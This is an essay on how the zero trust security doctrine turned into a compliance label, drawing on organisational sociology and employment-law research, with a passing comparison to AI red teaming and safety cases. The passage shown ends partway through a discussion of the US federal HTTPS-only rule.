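# How security doctrines become compliance labels: zero trust and what it predicts for AI safety frameworks

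## What zero trust is and where it came from

Zero trust is the computer security doctrine that a system should check every request against a policy covering who is asking, from what device, and for which file or program. The system should not trust a request merely because of where on the network it comes from. The doctrine arose in opposition to the perimeter model, in which an organisation guards the edge of its private network and lets the people and machines inside reach one another more or less freely.

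John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, named the doctrine in 2010, though corporate security chiefs and US military engineers had been arguing much the same thing for several years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a reference document on it in 2020. In 2021, President Joe Biden told federal agencies to plan for it, and security companies now sell products under its name. Zero trust began as an argument about network design and became something an organisation can buy or claim to have. The same could happen to terms that AI developers and governments have begun to rely on, such as "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).

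### The perimeter model

A firewall is a device at the boundary of a network that lets some kinds of traffic through and blocks the rest. Companies began to install firewalls when they connected their private networks to the internet in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a history drawn from archives and interviews, describe early incidents that gave them reason to, including high school students getting into US Defense Department networks in 1983 and the Morris worm, a self-copying program that slowed the entire internet in November 1988. Firewalls also saved labour, because a large organisation might run tens of thousands of machines on different operating systems, and its staff could hardly configure them all well. Participants in a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the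 internet's technical design, concluded that firewalls were in some sense a reaction to this administrative problem more than a solution to a security one.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), an article about Google's own network, compares perimeter security to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Ward and Beyer write that this works well enough while all employees work in company-owned buildings. But anyone who gets past the gate can move freely inside.

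An intruder therefore needs only one way in. A stolen password or an infected attachment gives control of one machine, and because that machine has an inside address, it can connect to file servers, databases and other staff computers. The intruder searches it for more passwords, uses them to log in elsewhere, and repeats the process until finding something valuable. Security staff call this lateral movement. NIST engineer Alper Kerman cites the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, as an example in *Zero Trust Cybersecurity*. Attackers entered the agency's network with stolen credentials and installed malware as a back door, then raised their privileges and moved between information systems. The breach exposed an estimated 22.1 million records, including those of people who had undergone background checks and of their relatives and friends.

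The people who built the first firewalls knew about this weakness. Bill Cheswick, who set up the gateway between AT&T's private network and the early internet, warned in 1990 of a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. By the early 2000s the shell itself had many holes.

### Four beginnings

The first organised campaign against the perimeter came from customers. In 2003 a group of chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a company's data, founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. Their employers included Royal Mail, the chemical company ICI, BP and Standard Chartered Bank, and business kept crossing the boundary they were supposed to defend. Oil companies had to exchange data with the contractors who carried out seismic surveys and maintained rigs, and staff worked from other firms' offices. Paul Simmonds, one of the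 founders, told Spencer and Pizio that AstraZeneca in the 1990s had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter, and 2,500 firewall rules that he did not understand and nobody had documented.

The forum called its position de-perimeterisation, a term from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail's research group. Measham had been thinking about cash machines. Some cash canisters spray ink over the banknotes when a thief forces them open. This makes the notes worthless to the thief, so the bank can install lighter machines in more places. Forum members concluded that protection belongs around the thing of value, and they spoke of "shrinking" the perimeter until it enclosed a single asset.

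The Jericho Forum set out its principles in 2007 as eleven Commandments, which are milder than the later name "zero trust" would suggest. They allow boundary firewalls to stay for basic protection, so long as individual systems and data can also protect themselves. The sixth asks for "declared and transparent levels of trust" rather than no trust at all. Members also meant to use their purchasing power. Simmonds described taking the principles to vendors, with the budgets of thirty global organisations behind him, and promising to buy whatever met them. A writer at the research firm Securosis called de-perimeterisation "silly", arguing that the perimeter was changing but not disappearing, and found most of the Commandments obvious. The forum closed in 2013.

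US military engineers were working on a related problem in the same years. The Defense Department wanted one network, the Global Information Grid, to join the systems of all its services, over links that might run through hostile territory. Julie Tarr, the senior engineer on the design, and her deputy, Tony DeSimone, compared two ways of building the network's core (Tarr and DeSimone, 2007). In a "striped core", gateways along the route decrypt each packet of data, read it and encrypt it again. In a "black core", the packet stays encrypted until it reaches its destination. They preferred the black core because every gateway that handles readable data is a potential point of attack, according to Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009).

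The black core is linked to zero trust by the purpose the department gave it. The department's *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) presents it as part of a move from protecting a perimeter to protecting individual transactions, although encrypting traffic along the whole route is different from checking every request. In 2009 the black core was still mostly a plan. Routers could not easily prioritise an urgent phone call inside a packet they could not read. Incentives were also a problem. Dow Street, an engineer who had helped plan the routing, told Defense One that the benefits would come only once a large number of major programmes had joined, whereas project managers answered for results on their own missions and facilities.

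Kindervag wrote for executives who pay Forrester for research and advice. According to a staff biography, Forrester's *John Kindervag*, he had previously worked as a security architect and as a penetration tester, someone who breaks into clients' systems to report the faults. His main concern was the threat from insiders. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for credit bureaus. A criminal ring offered Cummings $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for the ring kept downloading reports until 2002. The thieves took about 30,000 identities, and it was a customer of the credit bureaus, not the bureaus themselves, that noticed.

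Kindervag proposed that organisations secure access to every resource regardless of location, give each user only the access the job requires and strictly enforce that limit, and inspect and log all traffic, internal and external. Little of this was new, and Kindervag credits the Jericho Forum in an endnote. Spencer and Pizio argue that the innovation was the metaphor, which sorts equipment into the kind that "trusts" and the kind that does not. Kindervag insisted that zero trust was a way of thinking, not a project that a company could finish. Yet when he introduced the name, he also advised readers that budgets for ordinary security upgrades might be more attractive if labelled zero trust, and that the concept could ease their compliance burdens.

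Google built a working version of zero trust called BeyondCorp. *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, an e-book from the security vendor Duo, describes it as a response to attacks such as Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign of intrusions that reached Google. Ward and Beyer describe how the company moved its internal applications onto the public internet, behind a proxy that checks every request, and stopped treating the office network as privileged. Employees could then work from a coffee shop without a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted tunnel that remote staff usually use to enter a company's network.

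The engineering effort was large. Before Google moved a laptop to the new, unprivileged network, a monitor on the machine had to show for thirty days running that more than 99.9 per cent of its traffic would still get through. The monitor then blocked the rest for another thirty days. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a later article in the series, reports that just to know the state of each device, Google needed an inventory with more than 15 data sources and about three million updates a day. Some services could not meet the new rules at once, so the team allowed exceptions, each with an owner and an expiry date, both enforced in software. Google reported that by May 2020 most of its staff used BeyondCorp every day.

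Academic research had little part in the origins of zero trust. DeSimone's laboratory belongs to a university, but he did the work for the Pentagon. The other authors were corporate security chiefs, an industry analyst and Google staff working on an internal project. Their evidence reflects where they worked. The Commandments are a list of principles, Kindervag argued from criminal cases, and the figures in Google's articles describe a migration. They had good reasons to think that the perimeter had failed, but none of them measured how much safer the alternative was.

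### One request for a payroll file

Suppose a payroll clerk, working at home on a company laptop, tries to open the file of this month's salaries. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) divides the handling of such a request between two components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the connection, and a policy enforcement point, which sits between the laptop and the file, opens or closes it accordingly.

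1. The enforcement point, which consists of a program on the laptop and a gateway in front of the payroll server, stops the request and passes it to the decision point. The laptop has no connection to the server yet.
2. The decision point establishes who is asking. The clerk has entered a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and the staff database lists the clerk as a member of the payroll group.
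3. It looks up the state of the laptop. In Google's system a machine that lacks minor updates loses access to some applications, one that lacks a critical security patch can reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen one can reach nothing.
4. It compares these facts with the policy for this particular file. Ward and Beyer give the example of a finance application that admits only employees in the finance operations group, on company-managed machines that are not engineering devices. The policy may also take in the time, the location and any departure from the clerk's usual behaviour.
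5. If everything passes, the enforcement point opens an encrypted channel for this session and closes it when the work ends or an alarm goes off. A clerk who next wants the personnel database has to obtain access to that separately.

Google goes further than the last step requires and repeats its check on every request.

Under the perimeter model, the same clerk logs in to the VPN, passes one check at the boundary and is then on the internal network. The payroll server may well require its own password, but any machine inside can connect to it and try one, and the model doesn't require checking the state of the laptop. Rose and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport, where passengers pass through a single checkpoint and then mingle in the departure area, all equally trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects, which shrinks the area of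 shared trust behind it. The table shows, in simplified form, what different people encounter when they request the payroll file.

| Who asks | Perimeter model | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk at home, laptop up to date | One check at the VPN, then the internal network | The payroll file, for one session |
| Payroll clerk, laptop without a critical patch | The same access as before | Refusal until the laptop has the patch |
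| Intruder in control of a marketing employee's office computer | A connection to the payroll server and the chance to try stolen passwords on it | Refusal, because the marketing account has no right to the file |
| Intruder with the clerk's password and an unknown computer | Access, if the VPN asks only for a password | Refusal, because the device is not in the inventory |
| Payroll clerk who means to steal | Access | Access |

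### What the check cannot stop

The dishonest clerk gets through because the check tests for permission, which the clerk has. Kindervag's paper describes a real payroll case. Cynthia Whitehead, who worked for the staffing company Randstad, reactivated the records of more than a dozen former employees, entered them as currently at work, and collected about $300,000 in their wages over three years. Her position gave her access to those records, so a test of identity, device and policy would presumably have passed her requests every time. Kindervag's third rule, on inspection and logging, is more likely to catch this kind of fraud, but only if somebody reads the logs and recognises the pattern, and fraudulent payroll entries look much like legitimate ones. By contrast, a system that admitted only devices on a current inventory would probably have shut out Cummings's laptop.

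An outsider can get the same result by taking over a valid user's account and device. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and company-issued machine may still reach the employee database. They expect attackers to concentrate on the accounts with the most useful access, since breaking into one account or machine no longer gives access to everything else. Attackers also have reason to target the decision point itself. An administrator who can change its rules can admit anyone, by malice or by mistake, and if it goes offline the whole organisation may have to stop work. Zero trust largely does not cover public websites that require no login. It is therefore sensible to claim only that zero trust limits how far an intruder can get from one stolen account or infected machine, which is less than the name suggests.

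### Doctrine, standard, mandate, product, label

The history of zero trust has five overlapping stages. It began as a doctrine among the people described above, who argued about how to design networks and, at Google, rebuilt one. It became a standard in August 2020 with the NIST document, which is formally guidance, though Spencer and Pizio describe it as a globally recognised reference point for regulators and the organisations they regulate. Forrester, which had an interest in the outcome, promoted its model to NIST in a written submission. Zero trust became a mandate in May 2021, when Biden's executive order gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to plan how to adopt the architecture.

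The product stage began before the mandate. In 2020, Rose and colleagues already referred to zero trust products on the market. Spencer and Pizio trace the commercial appeal to Kindervag's rebranding. The Jericho Forum had spent years telling vendors what large companies wanted. Once the idea had a memorable name, Spencer and Pizio write, vendors "also knew how to sell it".

A compliance label is a name or certificate that an organisation uses to show it meets a requirement, regardless of what it does in practice. Zero trust becomes one when an organisation can satisfy an auditor, a customer or a superior just by using the phrase. One agency may check every request for its payroll file, while another has only bought a new login page and left the network behind it unchanged. Both can report that they have adopted zero trust, and an outsider who sees only the reports cannot tell them apart.

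## The view that labels displace practice

Sociologists who study organisations have a theory about why two agencies can file the same report on zero trust when only one has changed its network. Once lawmakers, customers and professional peers expect a practice, an organisation gets most of the benefit from adopting it on paper, while most of the cost comes from carrying it out. Many organisations will therefore adopt the name long before they change what they do, if they ever change it, and the people who read their reports have their own reasons not to look closely.

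### Adopting a structure for its appearance

The theory goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), in which two Stanford sociologists disputed the assumption that organisations create departments, policies and programmes because these coordinate work efficiently. Researchers who observed organisations from the inside kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to guide the work. If the structures did so little to coordinate work, organisations must have had another reason for creating so many of them.

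Meyer and Rowan's reason is legitimacy, the belief among staff and outsiders that an organisation conducts itself properly. Modern societies have ready-made structures that people regard as rational, such as a safety department or a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan call these structures myths because people assume they are valuable without asking what they achieve. They write that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services". An organisation without a safety programme looks negligent to insurers and courts, and may pay for it in premiums and damages. "No Smoking" signs protect it from that charge whether or not anyone enforces them. Similarly, a manager whose plan has failed can cite an economic forecast as proof of prudence, even if nobody read it.

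General rules often fit particular work badly, though. An organisation that strictly enforced every structure it had adopted would disrupt its own operations and create a public record of its failures. If it refused the rules, it would lose support. If it admitted that they did not fit, or promised reform, it would discredit its present arrangements. Meyer and Rowan argue that the stable solution is decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not watch closely. They keep goals vague and avoid data on results, much as hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Because inspection would expose the gap, managers minimise inspections or make them ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government officials also tend to accept credentials at face value, because a settled classification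 gives them more certainty than an inspection would.

Decoupling does not require fraud, because staff who believe in the official structure also work informally to keep things running. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their article presents theory without new data and ends with hypotheses for others to test.

The theory should apply best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Computer security is also hard to judge, since a company that knows of no breach may be well defended, lucky or unaware of the intruder. However, a school can operate for decades with a gap between its official curriculum and its lessons, while adversaries look for gaps in a company's security.

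### Pressure to look alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell ask why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, a process they call isomorphism. They define three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure stems from political influence and the problem of legitimacy, and leads managers to obey. Mimetic pressure stems from standard responses to uncertainty, and leads managers to copy other organisations. Normative pressure stems from the growth of professions, and leads managers to do what they were trained to consider proper.

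*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a case that DiMaggio and Powell saw first-hand. WNET, New York's public television station, faced massive budget cuts under the Reagan administration and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and consultants advised it to reorganise from the top down to seem modern. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compare such consultants to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because they spread a few organisational models across the country.

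A chief information security officer faces all of these pressures. A government order is coercive. An officer who cannot tell which defences work has good reason to copy Google, and officers who hold the same certificates and attend the same conferences tend to agree on what a competent department has. These pressures would be about as strong even if the practice being adopted did not work.

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, paid more attention to the suppliers of ideas. *Management Fashion* (1996) describes consultants, management writers, business schools and the business press competing to persuade managers that a technique is at the forefront of progress. Managers want to appear both rational and up to date. Once everyone has adopted a technique, it no longer sets anyone apart, and demand moves to a newer name. Real economic and technical problems also shape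 what managers want, so Abrahamson did not think fashions were worthless. But a fashion may last only a few years, and rebuilding a network can take longer, so managers may withdraw attention and money before the engineers finish. Kindervag's advice that budgets might be more attractive under the zero trust name was an early sign that the name had a value separate from the engineering.

### What an auditor can check

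Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubted that auditing would be a simple remedy for labels displacing practice, even though an auditor's job is to compare claims with facts. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) examines how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Checking the work itself is expensive, takes specialist knowledge and often yields no clear verdict, so auditors tend to examine the system of controls around it. They look for a policy, a person responsible for it and records of regular reviews, and organisations learn to supply all three.

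In the payroll file example, an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the organisation has a written access policy, that it bought a gateway to enforce it, and that a manager signed the last quarterly review of who may open what. None of this shows that an intruder on a marketing employee's computer cannot reach the payroll server. To find that out, someone has to try to reach the server from such a computer.

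Power thought audits could fail in two ways. In decoupling, a term from Meyer and Rowan, a compliance office deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. In what Power calls colonisation, staff reshape their work around whatever leaves a record. This changes practice, but not necessarily for the better. A security team might spend its week documenting reviews of access rights and have no time left to remove rights that nobody needs.

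Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, extend the idea of decoupling to organisations that do what they promised. After reviewing existing research, they argue that demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align their practice with their policy. A gap between means and ends then becomes more common and more consequential, as organisations carry out policies but nobody can tell whether those policies achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell expect that as organisations try to monitor and evaluate such activities, their internal structures will grow more complex, reform will never end, and resources will often be diverted from core goals.

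This addition makes the view harder to answer with better inspection. Suppose an agency inventories its devices, checks every request and reports its progress each quarter. An inspector would find no gap between policy and practice. The agency might still not know whether intruders now do less damage, and the reporting would take staff time either way.

### Grievance procedures in American courts

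The best-documented example comes from employment law. In the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes, the US Congress forbade employers to discriminate but left largely unclear what they had to do to comply. Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, traced what employers did next and how judges responded.

*Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) studies the spread of grievance procedures, which are formal channels for employee complaints, to nonunion workers. No anti-discrimination statute explicitly required these procedures. Edelman argues that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers responded by offering a form of due process. The employers most vulnerable to this pressure were those close to the public sphere, those with many employees and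 those with a distinct personnel department. Size is ambiguous evidence for this explanation, because a large workforce also gives an employer practical reasons to handle complaints formally, but it is harder to see why closeness to the public sphere would.

Many of the new structures did little to stop discrimination. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites earlier research on compliance offices with no real authority to change discriminatory behaviour, and on disciplinary policies that managers used to cover up discrimination. Employers' lawyers still assured their clients that such structures could protect them from liability, and then argued the same to judges.

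Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that ideas about compliance that start inside regulated organisations eventually become part of the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred from an employer's policy or procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the policy worked. Deference increased over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable.

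Krieger and colleagues give examples from the opinions. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), a federal appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, partly because the dismissed employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had been reducing its workforce, although he was the only person it dismissed. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy required the employee to report first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and gave her no guarantee against retaliation. The judge acknowledged these facts but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

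Other judges did examine the policies that employers cited. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman lost a promotion and her employer cited its rule against employing relatives. The court decided in her favour after finding that her promotion would not have broken the rule and that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there.

For the 2015 article, Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to measure how deference relates to the outcome. Law students with at least 100 hours of training had coded how judges treated 45 types of structure, from anti-discrimination policies to employee handbooks. The statistical model held constant the type of court, the legal theory, the year and the plaintiff's sex, race and occupation, among other things. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds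 of winning at least part of the case (the chance of winning something divided by the chance of winning nothing). Each structure that a judge examined and found adequate was associated with a fall of about 70 per cent. The fall was therefore nearly as large when the judge had not examined the structure, and judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved. By 1999 deference appeared in more than 35 per cent of district court opinions. In the appeals courts it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 per cent of cases by the mid-1990s.

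Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions cannot show whether judges decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards, but two of their checks count against this as the whole explanation. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for judgment without a trial in cases about intentional discrimination, where the rules forbid judges to draw inferences against the employee. They add that the direction of cause matters little to the wider cycle, because either way employers read the published opinions and learn that an ineffective procedure will protect them.

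The study also covers only complaints that led to a judicial opinion, which most never do, and the coders recorded how judges reasoned, not whether discrimination had taken place. The data are therefore better evidence that courts accepted labels than that the labels were empty. To show that they were empty, Krieger and colleagues rely on other research, including the studies of powerless compliance offices.

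Employers thus helped to write the standard by which courts judged them, without having to lobby for it. Congress had named a result and left the means open, so employers, advised by personnel managers and lawyers, chose measures they could afford and control. As more employers adopted those measures, the measures came to look like what any responsible employer has. A judge usually cannot observe an employer's motive, and so may be tempted to ask instead whether the employer behaved as responsible employers do. In 1998 the Supreme Court's decisions in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* made grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies formally relevant in harassment cases. A regulator who asks companies for "reasonable" or "appropriate" security invites companies to shape the standard in the same way, because the obvious way to learn what is reasonable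 is to look at what companies already do.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, claims to follow any widely required doctrine should spread faster than the practice itself. A company can announce zero trust in a press release, but Google had to rebuild its network to practice it. The gap between claims and practice should be widest where outsiders can see the announcement but not the network.

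Late adopters should also be more likely than early ones to take up the practice mainly for appearance, without building it into daily work. The founders of the Jericho Forum were trying to solve a problem in their own networks. An organisation that adopts zero trust ten years later, when doing without it has begun to look negligent, may have no such problem in mind. It may also find ready-made templates and products that let it claim the name with little effort.

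Finally, if labels displace practice, audits would mostly test documents. Scores would then rise from year to year with little change in what an intruder could reach, and organisations that had just passed an audit would suffer breaches through the weaknesses that the audited policy was supposed to remove.

### When is adoption merely symbolic?

The main objection to this view is that its supporters can call any partial adoption symbolic after the fact. Every large change takes years to complete. An observer who visited Google midway through its migration would have found a policy of trusting no network, many staff still on the old network, and a list of approved exceptions. Only later events showed that this gap between policy and practice was a stage in the migration. Bromley and Powell's addition makes the problem worse, because it counts organisations as decoupled if they follow their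 policies without proof of results, as well as if they don't follow them. Very few organisations would fall outside that definition.

The motives behind a gap between policy and practice are also hard to read from outside. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it. On paper, a company whose local office has never heard of headquarters' policy looks the same as one whose directors never meant to apply it.

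To make the view testable, its holders would have to say in advance what counts as practice and how long an honest adopter may take. For zero trust, the measure might be the share of internal requests covered by a policy check after five years, taken from system logs, not questionnaires. It would count against the view if that share matched what organisations claimed by then, or if late adopters had done as much as early ones after the same number of years. Aud­it results that matched those of penetration tests would also count against it. So would practice that continued after the requirement ended, because an organisation has little reason to maintain an expensive formality once nobody checks. The strongest evidence against the view would be fewer or smaller breaches among adopters than among similar organisations that had not adopted, a comparison that Angst and colleagues attempted with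 American hospitals.

One result from employment law contradicts the strongest form of this view. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little for women and minorities. But it also found that employers increased the number of women and minorities among their managers when they had agreed with the government on goals and timetables for hiring or promotion and were held accountable for them.

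## The view that a diluted doctrine still raises the minimum

A doctrine that loosens as it spreads may do more good than one that stays strict and rare. People who take this view can accept that most organisations claiming zero trust do less than the name implies, because they care whether those organisations are safer than they would otherwise have been. They see dilution, the loosening of what a term requires so that more organisations can claim it, as necessary for a doctrine to spread and usually worth accepting.

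### Adapting a practice so that others can use it

Google's version of zero trust depended on a constantly updated device inventory and engineers who could write their own traffic monitor. A county hospital is unlikely to have either. If zero trust had meant only what Google did, few organisations could have adopted it.

Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010), in *Made to Fit*, argue that adaptation is more likely to be the rule than the exception when a management practice spreads. They describe each adopted version on two scales. Fidelity is how closely it resembles earlier versions in kind, and extensiveness is how far the organisation carries it out. A hospital that checks both user and device, but only for requests to see patient records, has a "low-dosage" version, with high fidelity and low extensiveness. One that checks users but not devices, on all its systems, has a "tailored" version, and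 one that checks only users, for a single application, has a "distant" version. Only a version that scores high on both scales is "full and true". An observer who asked only whether the practice matched its name would fail the other three versions alike, although they would differ greatly in how well they stopped an intruder.

Organisations adapt a practice when it does not fit their technology, culture or internal politics. Motorola invented Six Sigma, a method for reducing defects, but General Electric used it far more successfully because the company already had compatible systems for managing quality. Similarly, a rule that blocks unpatched laptops is of little use to an organisation that does not know which laptops it owns.

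Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that late adopters of a practice will mostly want the appearance of it. But where a practice fits poorly with existing technology, Ansari and colleagues expect early adopters, who know little about it, to copy it closely and on a small scale. They expect later adopters, who have more examples to learn from, to use looser versions more widely. Manufacturers did this with just-in-time production, which began as a strict way to control the pace of work and cut inventory, and grew into a broad programme against waste. Their paper, *Made to Fit*, is theoretical, and they accept that social pressure also pushes some late adopters into practices they don't need. But late adopters of zero trust do have more to draw on. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* documents 19 example systems that the institute and 24 collaborators built from commercially available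 technology, so an organisation can now buy much of what Google had to build.

Whoever spreads a doctrine can also limit how far adopters loosen it. *How are practices made to vary* describes an aerospace multinational that spread a quality programme by certifying its sites at progressive levels and deciding which parts of the programme the sites could change. Agencies use a similar approach for zero trust in their maturity models, which are graded scales from basic to advanced.

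### Money for a shared name

A security officer may struggle to get money for a device inventory, a new login system and a replacement for an old server by requesting each separately. Under a recognised name, the officer can request them as one programme. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required civilian agencies to submit a plan and a budget estimate for zero trust, and pointed them to the Technology Modernization Fund, a central source of money for such projects. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the fund made substantial zero trust awards in 2022, including one to the Office of Personnel Management, which had suffered the 2015 breach. Chris DeRusha, a former federal chief information security officer, put the government's total zero trust request for fiscal 2024 at about $12 billion. Some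 of that probably covered work agencies would have done anyway under another name.

Supporters add that a large market lowers prices, because sellers can spread development costs over more customers. This is plausible, but a fall in prices is harder to document than the number of products on sale, and a fashionable name can also help sellers charge more.

### Promises that other people can enforce

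The fullest argument that empty promises can have real effects comes from research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), the commitments companies make on matters such as pollution and human rights. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that differences between words and action are "not necessarily a bad thing" and can stimulate improvement. Aspirational talk here means stating ambitions that an organisation does not yet live up to.

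They start from the philosopher John Austin's observation that some statements are acts. A promise, for example, creates an obligation whether or not the speaker means to keep it. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three scholars, adds that what happens next depends on how other people take up the statement, and that talk alone is not enough. When a chief executive announces zero trust, the security team, customers and journalists can quote the announcement back. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*.

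Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, followed this process among banks. The Equator Principles, which banks set up in 2003, are a standard for judging the environmental and social risks of large projects such as dams and mines. Joining was easy, and one campaigner said a press release was enough. In the early years banks talked mainly about how many of them had joined, while campaigners accused them of changing nothing. Between 2007 and 2010 the banks' own documents increasingly discussed what campaigners had been demanding: internal policies, training and public reporting. Interviewees also said that some of the specialists banks had put in charge of the principles pressed their colleagues to go further, sometimes in alliance with the campaigners outside.

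Haack and colleagues call this creeping commitment. They infer that decoupling, which Meyer and Rowan saw as a stable arrangement, may be a passing phase. Their evidence is what banks wrote and what people told the researchers, and they acknowledge that it cannot show directly whether any particular bank closed the gap between its policy and its lending.

### A journey with no destination

Officials often describe zero trust as a journey. Rose and colleagues used the word in 2020 to explain that organisations need not replace all their technology at once. In its strategy, OMB calls the move a "multi-year journey" towards "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity", and describes the strategy as a starting point. In 2024 Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer, told a conference that zero trust "is not a destination".

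It is reasonable to describe zero trust as a journey, because staff, devices and attackers keep changing, so access policy is never finished, and each step can close some routes to an intruder before the next one begins. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025) reports that the Defense Department's 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the activities in its target level of zero trust by February 2025. A critic would say the department had failed to practise what it announced, but someone who accepts the journey argument would count the completed activities as an improvement, with two and a half years left before the deadline.

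If the journey has no destination, an agency cannot fail at it, even if it stops after buying a login page. Officials also use the metaphor inconsistently. In the same speech, Martorana said that agencies had moved from 81 to 87 per cent completion, which makes sense only if there is an endpoint. OMB's strategy quotes the statement in President Biden's order that "Incremental improvements will not give us the security we need". The argument is more persuasive when the journey has dated milestones, such as the specific goals OMB set for the end of fiscal 2024.

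### Five per cent against sixty

A weaker version of a doctrine can prevent more breaches than the strict one if enough more organisations adopt it. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, which makes 100 breaches on average. Five per cent of them would adopt the strict doctrine in full, and it would cut their risk by 60 per cent. Sixty per cent would adopt the weaker version. The table shows how much the weaker version would have to cut risk to prevent as many breaches as the strict one.

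| | Strict version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 50 | 600 |
| Breaches a year among them without it | 5 | 60 |
| Cut in each adopter's risk | 60% | 5% |
| Breaches prevented a year | 3 | 3 |

The weak version has twelve times as many adopters, so it needs only a twelfth of the strict version's effect to prevent as many breaches. If it cuts risk by more than 5 per cent, it prevents more. Even a strict version that stopped every breach among its adopters would prevent fewer in total than a weak one that stopped 8.4 per cent. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies a short list of basic controls, is based on similar reasoning.

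The result depends on treating all breaches as equally bad. If the 50 strict adopters are the largest organisations, and a breach at one of them does ten times the damage, then the weak version, adopted by the same 50 and 550 others, would have to cut risk by about 29 per cent to prevent as much damage as the strict one. The result also depends on the kind of attacker. A half-built system may stop a criminal who tries one common method and moves on, but an intelligence service will look for the route that is still open.

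### The HTTPS-only rule

The best real case for this view is OMB's June 2015 order that federal agencies serve all their public websites and web services only over HTTPS by 31 December 2016. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser verify the site's identity. Without it, someone in control of a network along the way, such as a café's wireless network, can read or alter the pages. *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, the web version of OMB's order, also requires HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), through which a site instructs browsers to insist on HTTPS for at least the next year. New sites had to comply from launch. OMB encouraged HTTPS on internal networks but did not require it.

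This is far less than zero trust demands, and OMB acknowledged that HTTPS does not protect a web server from hackers. But anyone could check an agency's compliance without its help, because a public web server answers requests from any computer. 18F, a digital services team in the General Services Administration, scanned the main federal domains roughly once a week. It tested whether each domain supported HTTPS, redirected insecure connections to HTTPS, and sent a strong HSTS instruction. A public dashboard displayed the results. The Department of Homeland Security also sent reports to agencies' chief information security officers and published its scanner's code.

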